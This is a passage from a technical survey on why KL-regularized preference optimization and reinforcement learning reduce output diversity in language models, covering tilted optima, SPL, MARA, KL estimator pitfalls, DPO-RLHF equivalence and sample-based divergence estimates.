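In preference optimization, the rewards come from people's comparisons, so a small β magnifies the majority's preference. In the earlier example, where 80% of raters prefer y to y′, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log 4. If the reference model gives y and y′ equal probability, the optimum favors y by 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 0.1, that ratio is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

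This example comes from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper proves that with two possible answers, the optimum for both RLHF and DPO is proportional to π_ref(y)p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. It gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. At β = 0.01, the ratio in the example rises to about 10⁶⁰.

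Slocum and colleagues also suggest that if a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimum would still choose one of them nearly all the time. That depends on how weak the preference is. With a 51–49 split, the optimum favors the preferred synonym by only 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.1, but by 55 to 1 at β = 0.01. An exact tie leaves the reference ratio unchanged. They also describe a geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. If raters choose between the two methods in those proportions, the optimum favors synthetic methods by about 58 to 1 at β = 0.1, and a model that rarely tries coordinates will do badly on a problem that requires them.

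In the 80–20 example, a policy that reaches the million-to-one optimum is mode-seeking only when compared with the raters' preferences instead of with that optimum.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. This is a little misleading, because the penalty is the only part of the objective that resists concentration. Without it, the best policy would always answer y. Their more useful point is that the penalty does two jobs with one coefficient:

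KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The entropy H(π) measures how spread out the policy is. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) measures how unlikely the policy's answers are, on average, under the reference policy. Because β weights both terms, raising it to get more varied output also ties the policy more closely to the reference.

Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the two terms separate coefficients and maximizes

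E_π[r(y)] + αH(π) − βH(π, π_ref).

The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α), and setting α = β recovers the ordinary objective. There is also a version that trains directly on pairs, like DPO, by minimizing

−log σ(α log [π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β log [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]).

In the 80–20 example with β = 0.1, doubling α to 0.2 lowers the ratio from about a million to 1,024. At α = 1 the ratio is 4 to 1, the same as among the raters, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation. But the reference probabilities are then raised to the power 0.1. If two answers earn equal rewards and one is a thousand times less likely under the reference policy, it ends up about half as likely. Since the reference policy also keeps the text fluent, weakening its influence this much could produce a lot of bad output.

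Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best with α between β and 1, and that quality began to fall when α was too high. They also suggest that favoring the majority somewhat can help when disagreement is just noise. In the preference dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that was random error.

In a test of SPL, fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 100 short stories about a doctor and a family member. The DPO model often gave the doctor the same name. Sampling from it at temperature 1.4, which flattens the distribution for each token, gave more variety but also many non-words. SPL with α twice as large as β increased diversity by a similar amount with much less damage to the text. This is probably because SPL's target flattens the distribution over whole responses but keeps their ranking by probability, so the DPO optimum's most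 likely response stays the most likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same optimum for a KL penalty with a separate entropy bonus, where α is the sum of the two coefficients. A small bonus does little to even out the probabilities. With a reward gap of 0.1, adding an entropy coefficient of 0.001 to a KL coefficient of 0.001 still leaves a ratio of about 5 × 10²¹.

### A model that must answer 1 or 2

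GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it to generate 1 or 2 uniformly at random, in a fixed format with space for reasoning before the answer. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Each answer counts as a mode. They measured diversity by the entropy of the split between the two answers, which is 0.69 for an even split and 0 when the model always gives the same answer. They used several random seeds, values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, and both directions of the KL penalty.

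Most runs reached nearly the full reward. All but one of the unmodified runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the untrained model was already biased toward.

The formula predicts that, at the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s equals the ratio among the untrained model's correctly formatted answers, whatever β is. This holds even when different reasoning leads to the same answer, because every correct response gets the same multiplier. If the untrained model produced four 1s for every 2, every run should end with about 80% 1s and an entropy of 0.50. The optimum would look as collapsed as the trained models only if the untrained model favored 1 by something like hundreds to one. GX-Chen and colleagues don't report the untrained model's ratio.

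Even without that number, the reference ratio can't explain every run. Some collapsed runs settled on 2, and the optimum never favors 2 if the untrained model favors 1. In those runs, the optimizer must have moved the policy away from the optimum.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that GRPO without a KL penalty tends to amplify whichever correct answer is already most likely, so an arbitrary one can come to dominate even if all start equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same winner-takes-all tendency for exact gradients.

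GX-Chen and colleagues' runs did include a penalty, but a weak penalty corrects an imbalance very slowly. In a simple case, a policy with independent logits has already learned to give only valid answers and is trained with a reverse-KL penalty. Each step with a learning rate of 1 then removes a fraction of about 2βπ(1)π(2) of the gap between the policy's log ratio and the reference policy's. At β = 0.001 and a split of 99 to 1, that fraction is about 1 in 50,000, so the policy would stay close to 99 to 1 throughout a 500-step run, about the length of those in the experiment. A language model's shared parameters will change the exact rate, but the calculation shows why a run can finish far from an optimum that is much more diverse.

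The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), attributes collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used." That explanation is fair when the target is narrow, but it doesn't fit the runs that ended on 2. For the runs that ended on 1, a few thousand samples from the untrained model would show how much of the collapse was already in the target.

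### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the balancing condition to change the reward. The experimenter sets a threshold τ for a good answer. In each batch, the algorithm picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference policy considers most likely. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone, and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

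r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Substituting this into the formula for the tilted optimum cancels π_ref(y) and gives every good answer the same weight, π_ref(z)exp(r(z)/β). In the earlier three-answer example with β = 0.5, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1.69. The optimum then gives A and B a probability of 0.461 each and the wrong answer, C, 0.078. At β = 0.001, the same correction would raise B's reward by only 0.0014.

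On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned the format and still gave both answers nearly equally often. This also gives a clue about the missing reference ratio. MARA can only give the bonus to a 2 that the policy samples, so these results would be surprising if the untrained model almost never produced one. But MARA's success doesn't show whether the target or the optimizer causes a loss of diversity without it. The bonus for the rarer answer changes every update, so it could counteract a winner-takes-all tendency in the optimizer even if the original target was already diverse.

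In a second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for open-ended chat on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with rewards from a separate model. They compared GRPO, a similar algorithm called RLOO, and RLOO with MARA. They sampled ten responses to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. In the table, "varied wording" measures how many different short word sequences appear, "semantic diversity" is the average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meanings, and "distinct answers" estimates how many of the ten responses differ in substance.

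| Model | Test reward | Varied wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did better on test reward, wording and distinct answers. With a reverse-KL penalty, its semantic diversity was the lowest of any model, and with a forward-KL penalty it only matched GRPO's. These differences are smaller than the standard errors of 0.008 to 0.009, so the safest reading is that MARA didn't improve semantic diversity. All the trained models had much lower semantic diversity than the untrained one. The reverse-KL version's gain in distinct answers, from 3.88 to 4.14, is also uncertain because both figures have standard errors of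 about 0.24.

MARA's target may partly explain the mixed results, because it equalizes the probability of individual strings rather than of modes. If one good answer has 100 acceptable wordings and another has only one, the first gets 100 times as much total probability. A model trained toward this target could therefore vary its wording more without varying its meaning more.

The same pattern appears in one of GX-Chen and colleagues' drug-design tasks. At the lower of two reward thresholds, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But MARA scored lower than the standard method, 59 to 67, on a measure that counts structurally dissimilar molecules.

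### Using the forward KL as the penalty

Changing the penalty from KL(π‖π_ref) to the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), gives the optimum β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) described earlier. This optimum preserves the reference ratio between equally rewarded answers, so the change doesn't help with the 1-or-2 problem. It can matter a great deal when rewards differ. For example, if two answers have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9, then at β = 0.001 the better answer is about 200 times as likely as the other under the forward-KL optimum, and about 10⁴³ times as likely under the ordinary optimum. Neither optimum is multimodal by GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, but the forward-KL optimum would still produce the second answer about once in 200 samples.

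GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode coverage depends more on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities than on the type of KL. This is right when rewards are equal, but too strong for cases like this one. By contrast, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the choice of divergence a powerful tool for keeping reasoning models diverse.

Comparing two gradients shows why, as mentioned earlier, training with this penalty doesn't amount to minimizing a forward KL to any fixed target. For the forward KL to a fixed target h, the benefit of adding a little probability to answer y is h(y)/π(y), apart from a constant shared by all answers. For reward with a forward-KL penalty, the benefit is r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y). For the two to agree, h would have to be proportional to

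βπ_ref(y) + [r(y) − c]π(y)

for some constant c. This contains the current policy, so the supposed target would move whenever the policy did, unless all the rewards were equal. The reason is that the reward is still an average over the policy's own samples. Only the penalty is an average over the reference policy's.

The difference is large for an answer that the policy has nearly lost. Suppose that, in the three-answer example with β = 0.05, training has left probability 0.998 on A and 0.001 each on B and C. The tilted optimum gives B about 0.20. With independent logits and a learning rate of 1, one step on the forward KL to that optimum raises B's score by about 0.199. One step on reward with a forward-KL penalty raises it by only about 0.005, because the penalty's effect is proportional to β and the reward contributes almost nothing for an answer this rare. The increase is about 0.0003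 with the usual reverse-KL penalty. The forward-KL penalty therefore restores B more than the reverse-KL penalty does, but much less than training on the forward KL to the optimum.

Following the forward-KL gradient toward the tilted optimum would require training the model to imitate samples drawn from that optimum, which is generally impractical. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods which keep high-reward samples and train on them can be seen as approximating this.

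### When the code optimizes a different objective

All these calculations assume that the training code optimizes the objective as written. Often it doesn't, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, discovered in published pseudocode and open-source projects. Training code has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers. Two common estimates for an answer y sampled from π are

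K1 = log [π(y)/π_ref(y)],

K3 = log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1.

K1 and K3 both give the correct KL(π‖π_ref) on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. But putting either one in the loss and using automatic differentiation on a fixed set of samples gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer appears, and this gradient captures only the first effect. For K1, it averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but no regularization. For K3, it averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of the intended KL(π‖π_ref).

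Tang and Munos confirmed this in a small problem whose optima are known exactly. With K3 in the loss, the policy approached the optimum for a forward-KL penalty, and taking more samples per update did not bring it to the tilted optimum. They also point out that K3's effect in the loss is accidental. Multiplying its last two terms, π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1, by any number λ leaves the KL estimate correct on average but multiplies the regularization by λ.

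Developers can instead subtract the estimate from the reward, treating the estimate as a fixed number. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The third column below follows from Tang and Munos's formulas for a policy that makes a single choice.

| Estimate | Placement | What the penalty minimizes on average | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
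|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| K3 | Loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |
| K3 | Reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Collapsed |

Using K3 in the reward especially harms rare answers. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.10 under the reference policy but only 0.001 under the current one. K1 is −4.6, so subtracting β times K1 from the reward gives the answer a bonus and helps it recover. But K3 is 94.4, so subtracting β times K3 gives the answer a large penalty, and the update makes it even rarer. A developer could lose modes this way even if the target were broad and the model could represent it.

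Shah and colleagues use "collapse" to mean a breakdown in training, and they measured accuracy without counting modes. The correct configuration, K1 in the reward, gave better accuracy on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. That result holds when the model trains on its own fresh samples. When the samples come from an older copy of the policy, none of the four configurations gives the correct gradient.

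Tang and Munos show that applying the penalty to each token of a response separately ignores how an early token affects the later ones. With K3 in the loss, the token-by-token version doesn't match even part of the gradient of any KL divergence between whole responses, so the formula for a single choice is only a guide to where a language model will end up.

GRPO's standard implementation puts K3 in the loss, so a GRPO model could differ greatly from the tilted optimum even if the optimizer had worked perfectly. For two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the optimum of the paper's objective favors the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³ to 1, while the optimum of the single-choice version of the code favors it by about 200 to 1.

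## Estimating how far a trained language model is from its optimum

A researcher who has the weights of both models and knows the reward can compute π(y), π_ref(y) and r(y) for any sampled answer y. Comparing the trained model with its tilted optimum also requires the constant Z and some way of averaging over the optimum's answers. Ji and colleagues attempted such a comparison for DPO, after arguing that DPO approaches the optimum through the forward KL.

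### DPO's loss as a forward KL

The argument starts from a more general version of DPO. For each prompt, a developer draws K answers from the reference policy and gives every answer two shares. Its target share is exp(r(y)/β), divided by the sum of that expression over all K answers. Its policy share is π(y)/π_ref(y), divided by the corresponding sum. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

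−Σ (target share of y) × log (policy share of y).

As K grows, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over reference samples approaches 1 and the average of exp(r(y)/β) approaches Z, so the sums no longer depend on which answers were sampled. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes the average of −log π(y) over the tilted optimum, which is equivalent to KL(p\*‖π). Ji and colleagues' method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), swaps the two sets of shares. With unlimited samples, its gradient is that of the reverse KL, KL(π‖p\*), which RLHF minimizes.

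The result for DPO requires infinitely many answers per prompt, all drawn from the reference policy, and a numerical reward for each. Ordinary DPO uses two answers per prompt and a label marking which one was preferred.

DPO multiplies the policy's log ratio by β instead of dividing the reward by β. Ji and colleagues show that the large-K loss then compares π_ref(y)exp(r(y)) with a flattened policy proportional to π(y)^β π_ref(y)^(1−β). The two match exactly when π is the tilted optimum, so the target stays the same, but the loss penalizes departures from it differently. In the three-answer example, where the narrowed policy gives B a probability of 0.010 instead of 0.176, the forward KL to the optimum is 0.356 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while the flattened comparison gives only 0.101 nats.

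With two answers, DPO minimizes forward KL only within each pair. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the raters' choice and the policy's implied choice, σ(βh), where h is again how much the log probability ratio between the two answers has grown relative to the reference. The policy that minimizes this loss is still p\* if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover every answer, and the model can represent p\*. If the model can't represent p\*, the policy with the lowest pairwise loss may not be the one closest to p\* in forward KL.

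Some of the mass-covering behavior remains. If an answer wins even one comparison, the loss grows without limit as that answer's probability falls toward zero and the losing answer's probability stays the same. This does not happen for an answer that never wins or never appears. If the pairs in the example come from the reference policy and the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the narrowed policy's average loss is 0.046 higher than the optimum's.

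The pairwise version of EXO shows what reversing the divergence does at this scale. With the label smoothing that Ji and colleagues use to avoid infinite values, the winner gets 0.999 and the loser gets 0.001. Before training, an EXO step on a pair has a weight of 1.7, and a DPO step has a weight of 0.5. For a pair that the policy gets badly wrong, with βh = −5, EXO's weight is only 0.08, while DPO's is 0.99. EXO therefore does little to correct a policy that has nearly stopped producing the preferred answer.

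The smoothing also gives EXO a finite optimum at βh = 6.9, whereas DPO's loss with unsmoothed labels keeps falling as h grows. So when the two methods are compared on preference pairs, they differ in their target as well as in the direction of the divergence.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, put a further condition on the link between the methods. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in the data,

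log [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] > −[r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β.

The RLHF optimum must therefore give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy strongly favors the rejected answer, because the KL penalty then keeps that answer more probable even at the optimum.

Whether the equivalence really fails depends on the labels. Suppose the reference policy gives y a probability of 1% and y′ 99%, raters prefer y 80% of the time, and β = 1. The left side of the inequality is −4.6 and the right side is −1.4, so the condition fails. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of y by 4, which raises its probability to 3.9%. DPO's average loss on these labels is

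−0.8 log σ(h) − 0.2 log σ(−h),

which is lowest at h = log 4, or the same 3.9%. The two methods share an optimum even though it favors the answer that most raters reject.

Yang and colleagues get a different result because they assume in their theorem that the answer with the higher reward always wins. DPO's loss then has no finite minimum, as with the unanimous raters earlier. But this also happens with a good reference policy, so the inequality doesn't separate the methods. They also warn that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favors the rejected answer, which is true under either kind of label. In the example, DPO minimizes the loss and leaves y′ at 96%. Someone who saw only the model's answers might conclude that it had failed to learn the preference or had collapsed onto y′, although the policy has reached its target exactly.

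### A test with a known reward

Ji and colleagues tested the methods on the task of continuing movie reviews with positive sentiment. They trained a classifier on IMDB reviews and defined the true reward as the classifier's log odds that a review is positive. The policies started from GPT-2 large. They trained some versions of DPO and EXO on pairs labeled with the true reward, and others using a reward model with K = 4 or 8 answers per prompt. They also tested PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

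Ji and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy, using four completions for each of 512 test prompts. EXO reached a higher reward at the same divergence, both with pairs and with a reward model, and beat DPO by a large margin on pairs. DPO with a reward model improved on DPO with pairs when K was 4, but its curve got worse when K rose to 8. They attribute this to the forward KL, which they expect to spread probability between the optimum's modes.

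These curves can also be used to compare how far checkpoints are from the optimum. Reward and divergence from the reference together determine the objective J, which falls short of its maximum by β times the reverse KL to p\*. At β = 0.1, a checkpoint with 0.5 more reward than another at the same divergence is 5 nats closer to the optimum in reverse KL. The test therefore evaluates every method by reverse KL, the quantity EXO trains on. A method that minimizes the forward KL with a limited model could do worse on this plot while keeping more of the optimum's modes, but the experimenters didn't count modes.

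Their tests on human preferences, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, make it harder to attribute all of EXO's advantage to the direction of the divergence. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the response raters had chosen. All three methods used a reward model.

| Method | Divergence to the optimum | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, reward-model version | Forward | 41% | 49% |
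| PPO | Reverse | 52% | 52% |
| EXO, reward-model version | Reverse | 64% | 60% |

PPO and EXO aim to minimize the same divergence, but the gap between them is at least as large as the gap between PPO and DPO. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the smaller gaps could be noise. The larger gaps suggest that the optimizer and its settings mattered about as much as the direction of the divergence.

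Ji and colleagues also compared the trained and optimal densities directly. For individual movie-review prompts, they drew 256 completions from the reference policy, estimated how much more or less likely each was under EXO, DPO and the optimum than under the reference policy, and smoothed the results into curves. EXO's curve stayed close to the optimum's where the reference probability was high, while DPO gave too much weight to completions that were rare under the reference. They don't give a number for either divergence.

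The estimate behind the optimum's curve is fragile. It weights each completion by exp(r/β), divided by the sum of these values over all 256 completions. If the plot uses the training value of β = 0.1, a review that the classifier rates 96% likely to be positive gets about 18,000 times the weight of one it rates 90% likely. A handful of completions could then determine the curve, with much of its shape coming from the smoothing. The method also can't produce a density ratio above 256. And because it normalizes each trained policy over the same 256 completions, it can't measure how much probability the policy has moved to other texts.

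### Estimating both divergences from samples

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out how to turn such samples into numbers. In the notation used here, the two divergences are

KL(π‖p\*) = E_π[log (π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β] + log Z,

KL(p\*‖π) = E_p\*[r(y)/β − log (π(y)/π_ref(y))] − log Z.

The constant Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over answers from the reference policy, so a researcher can estimate it by sampling and scoring those answers. The reverse KL is log Z − J(π)/β, where −J(π)/β is an average estimated with samples from the trained policy. For the forward KL, the researcher can reuse the reference samples through importance sampling, weighting each in proportion to exp(r(y)/β) so that the weighted samples approximate samples from p\*.

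In the three-answer example, Z is 4.195 and log Z is 1.434. The narrowed policy has J = 0.639, and dividing by β = 0.5 gives 1.278. Subtracting this from log Z gives the policy's reverse KL to the optimum, 0.156 nats, and its objective is 0.078 below the maximum. The forward KL is 0.356 nats, more than twice as large. This is because B is about seventeen times less likely under the policy than under the optimum, and the forward KL weights the log of that ratio by B's probability under the optimum, 0.176, while the reverse KL weights it by B's probability under the policy, 0.010.

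Even this easy case takes a fair number of samples. With 100 answers from the reference policy, the standard error of log Z is about 0.08, half the reverse KL. With 10,000 answers, it falls to 0.008. Ranking two checkpoints with the same reward, β and reference policy is easier because log Z cancels, leaving only the difference in J.

Pass/fail rewards simplify the work. If the reference policy is correct with probability a, then

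Z = 1 − a + a exp(1/β),

so estimating Z only requires the reference policy's accuracy. Exact samples from the optimum are also available. The researcher keeps every correct answer from the reference policy and keeps each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β).

A small β creates a different problem, because errors then dominate the reverse KL. With pass/fail rewards, the divergence splits into three parts:

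KL(π‖p\*) = D + μ KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1 − μ) KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻).

Here μ is the trained policy's accuracy, and D is the KL divergence between a coin with heads probability μ and one whose heads probability is the optimum's accuracy. The superscripts + and − denote conditioning on a correct or wrong response, respectively. In the example, all 0.156 nats come from the middle term, because the narrowed policy and the optimum are equally accurate.

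Suppose β = 0.001 and a policy is 80% accurate. The optimum is almost perfectly accurate, so D is about 200 nats. If the policy never gives B, the middle term is still only about 0.18, so a researcher who reported only D would learn almost nothing about lost answers. The middle term is easy to estimate separately, since KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) is the average of log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the policy's correct answers, plus log a, minus log μ.

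All these divergences compare the probabilities of individual strings rather than modes, so a policy that uses every method of solving a problem but always words each one the same way can be far from its optimum without having lost a mode. It is safer to infer from a small KL divergence that the policy has kept the optimum's modes, because grouping strings into modes cannot increase the divergence. For example, if the forward KL is 0.1, the policy must give at least 6.5% probability to any mode that has 20% under the optimum.

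### Answers that the samples miss

With a reward model, a few very rare answers can contribute most of Z. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer D a probability of 1 in 100,000, and D has a reward of 1.5 while every other answer has a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, D's weight is exp(15), or about 3.3 million, and every other answer's weight is 1. The true Z is 33.7, and the optimum gives D a probability of 97%.

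The usual check on such estimates is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a sample's weight. It equals the number of samples if all weights are equal and falls to 1 if a single sample dominates. With 1,000 answers from the reference policy, the estimates are:

| Samples | Chance of this outcome | Estimated log Z | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| D never appears | 99% | 0 | 1,000 |
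| D appears once | 1% | 8.09 | About 1 |
| Exact value | – | 3.52 | – |

The effective sample size gives a clear warning only if D appears. Otherwise it looks perfect, and even an untrained model seems to have reached the optimum, with an estimated reverse KL of 0 instead of 3.5 nats. If the trained policy has found D, the estimated reverse KL may be negative, which is a useful sign of trouble because a true KL divergence can't be negative.

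Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate estimates need roughly exp(KL(p\*‖π_ref)) samples when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average under the target. In the example with D, this divergence is 11.0 nats, so an accurate estimate needs about 62,000 samples. The 256 completions in the movie-review plots would be enough only if the divergence were at most about 5.5 nats.

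They also explain why checks based on the same samples can't fully solve the problem. They prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance is likely to fall below it by some fixed sample size, however different the two distributions are. They suggest instead tracking the largest weight's average share of the total, but give a counterexample much like D, in which one rare point has half the target's probability and the check shows no problem until that point is sampled.

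The effective sample size can also be too pessimistic. It reflects the variance of the weights, which depends on the chi-square divergence rather than the KL divergence. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, so a finite number of samples still gives a usable estimate. A low effective sample size is therefore a reason to collect more samples, but it doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong.

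Two-sided bounds on log Z give a better warning. The logarithm of the mean sampled weight is, on average, below log Z. Zhao and colleagues show that replacing one of the reference samples with an exact sample from the optimum turns this lower bound into an upper bound. In the example with D and 1,000 samples, the lower bound is 0.08 and the upper bound is about 7.9. This wide gap is a sign that the estimate has failed, and it appears even in the 99% of cases where the effective sample size looks perfect. With a million samples, the bounds are about 3.47 and 3.57.

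Getting the exact sample is the difficult part. With pass/fail rewards, any correct answer from the reference policy can serve as the sample when β is small. If a reward model's maximum is known, the researcher can accept reference answers with probability proportional to exp(r/β), but in the example this takes about 97,000 tries per accepted answer.

Some methods can reduce the computation needed to estimate Z. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) mentions tempering, which here would mean lowering β in stages and estimating the change in Z at each one. Zhao and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many answers at once and repeatedly copies the promising beginnings while dropping others. A learned function predicts how well each beginning will turn out. Poor predictions make the estimate of Z noisier, but it remains correct on average.

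If the researcher samples from the trained policy instead of the reference policy, the weights become π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/β)/π(y). This finds high-reward answers more often, but it can hide the loss that the researcher is looking for. A set of 100 answers from the narrowed policy has a 37% chance of containing no B. If it contains 88 As and 12 Cs, the estimated Z is 3.49 instead of 4.19, the estimated reverse KL is 0.003 instead of 0.156, and the effective sample size is 99 out of 100. All of these measures make the policy look almost optimal, even though it has nearly lost B.

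The reference policy gives B a probability of 0.10, so samples from it would almost certainly reveal the loss. Zhao and colleagues recommend the forward KL for this purpose, particularly for PPO, because it averages over the optimum's answers, including any that the trained model no longer gives.

### The filtered model as a target

In RLVR, a researcher can avoid choosing a value of β for the comparison by using the filtered model, the reference policy conditioned on being correct. Dymetman's formulas show how quickly the tilted optimum approaches it as β falls. Under the tilted optimum, wrong answers have a total probability of

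q = (1 − a) / [1 − a + a exp(1/β)],

where a is again the reference policy's accuracy. The probability of every correct answer is 1 − q times what it is under the filtered model. The forward KL from the filtered model to the tilted optimum is therefore −log(1 − q), which goes to zero with β. In the three-answer example, it is 0.127 at β = 0.5 and 0.000045 at β = 0.1.

Under the same formula, the effect of a fixed β depends on how accurate the reference policy is on a given problem. For the optimum to be 90% accurate, β must be 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

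In the other direction, the divergence from the tilted optimum to the filtered model is infinite at every β, because the tilted optimum always gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. Ordinary language models give every possible string at least a tiny probability, so their reverse KL to the filtered model is also infinite, whether they are nearly perfect or poor. An estimate from samples can still be finite, because the samples may include no wrong answers. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 correct answers in a row.

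Researchers can get a useful number either by conditioning the trained policy on correctness too, which gives the middle term KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) from before, or by estimating the forward KL. To estimate the forward KL, they sample the reference policy, keep the correct answers, and average log [π_ref(y)/π(y)] − log a over them. Dymetman also recommends the forward KL to the filtered model, or related α-divergences, as training objectives.

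Dymetman's three-token experiment shows how these measures behave when a model can't represent its target. The last token must match the first, but the restricted policy chooses it based only on the middle token. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, and the trained policies ended as follows.

| β | Entropy | Most likely strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
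| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

As β fell, the forward KL from the filtered model rose steadily to about 6.3 nats. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any set of answers, fell at first and then rose. The initial fall occurred because the policy was putting less probability on wrong strings, which outweighed the growing imbalance among correct ones. Someone who measured only total variation at moderate β would have missed the early loss of coverage.

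The restricted policy closest to the filtered model by forward KL is only 1.02 nats away, but it produces a correct string just 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the reference policy. Better coverage therefore comes with much lower accuracy, and most users who wanted only one correct answer would probably prefer the collapsed policy.

Dymetman attributes the collapse to limited capacity combined with a small β. A hand calculation suggests this explains only part of the collapse. A restricted policy that is always correct can pair each middle token with only one first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct strings. Limited capacity therefore rules out keeping all nine without errors, but it doesn't require dropping 111 and 222.

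A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in proportion to their reference probabilities is also always correct. Its KL penalty is −β log 0.18, because the reference policy gives the three strings a total probability of about 0.18. A policy that always answers 000 has a larger penalty, because 000 alone has a smaller reference probability, so the three-string policy scores higher on J at every β. The last stage of the collapse, from three strings to one, must have come from the optimization path, as it did in Dymetman's runs with a policy that could represent the filtered model.

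## Entropy and text diversity across the stages of post-training

In most studies of diversity, researchers sample several answers to each prompt before and after a stage of training and measure how much the answers vary, without estimating how far the trained model is from its optimum. In an early example, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

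Entropy is a natural first measure, but a fall in entropy proves little about mode-seeking, as the three-answer example shows. The values below are in nats.

| Policy | Entropy, all answers | Entropy, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.943 | 0.500 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.500 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| Narrowed | 0.420 | 0.062 |

Both optima have lower entropy than the reference policy only because they give less probability to wrong answers. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum has almost as little entropy as the narrowed policy, which gives B close to zero probability. Entropy can even be higher in a policy that nearly excludes B than in one that keeps it. A policy that gives A and C a probability of 0.495 each and B only 0.010 has an entropy of 0.742, well above that of the β = 0.1 optimum, which gives B 0.20.

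The second column separates the narrowed policy from the others. To calculate its values for a language model, a researcher must know which outputs are correct and which of those count as the same answer.

### Entropy of tokens, sequences and answers

Papers on language models use the word "entropy" for several quantities. The most common is token entropy, the uncertainty about the next token given the prompt x and the text so far, y_<t:

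H_t = −Σ π(v | x, y_<t) log π(v | x, y_<t),

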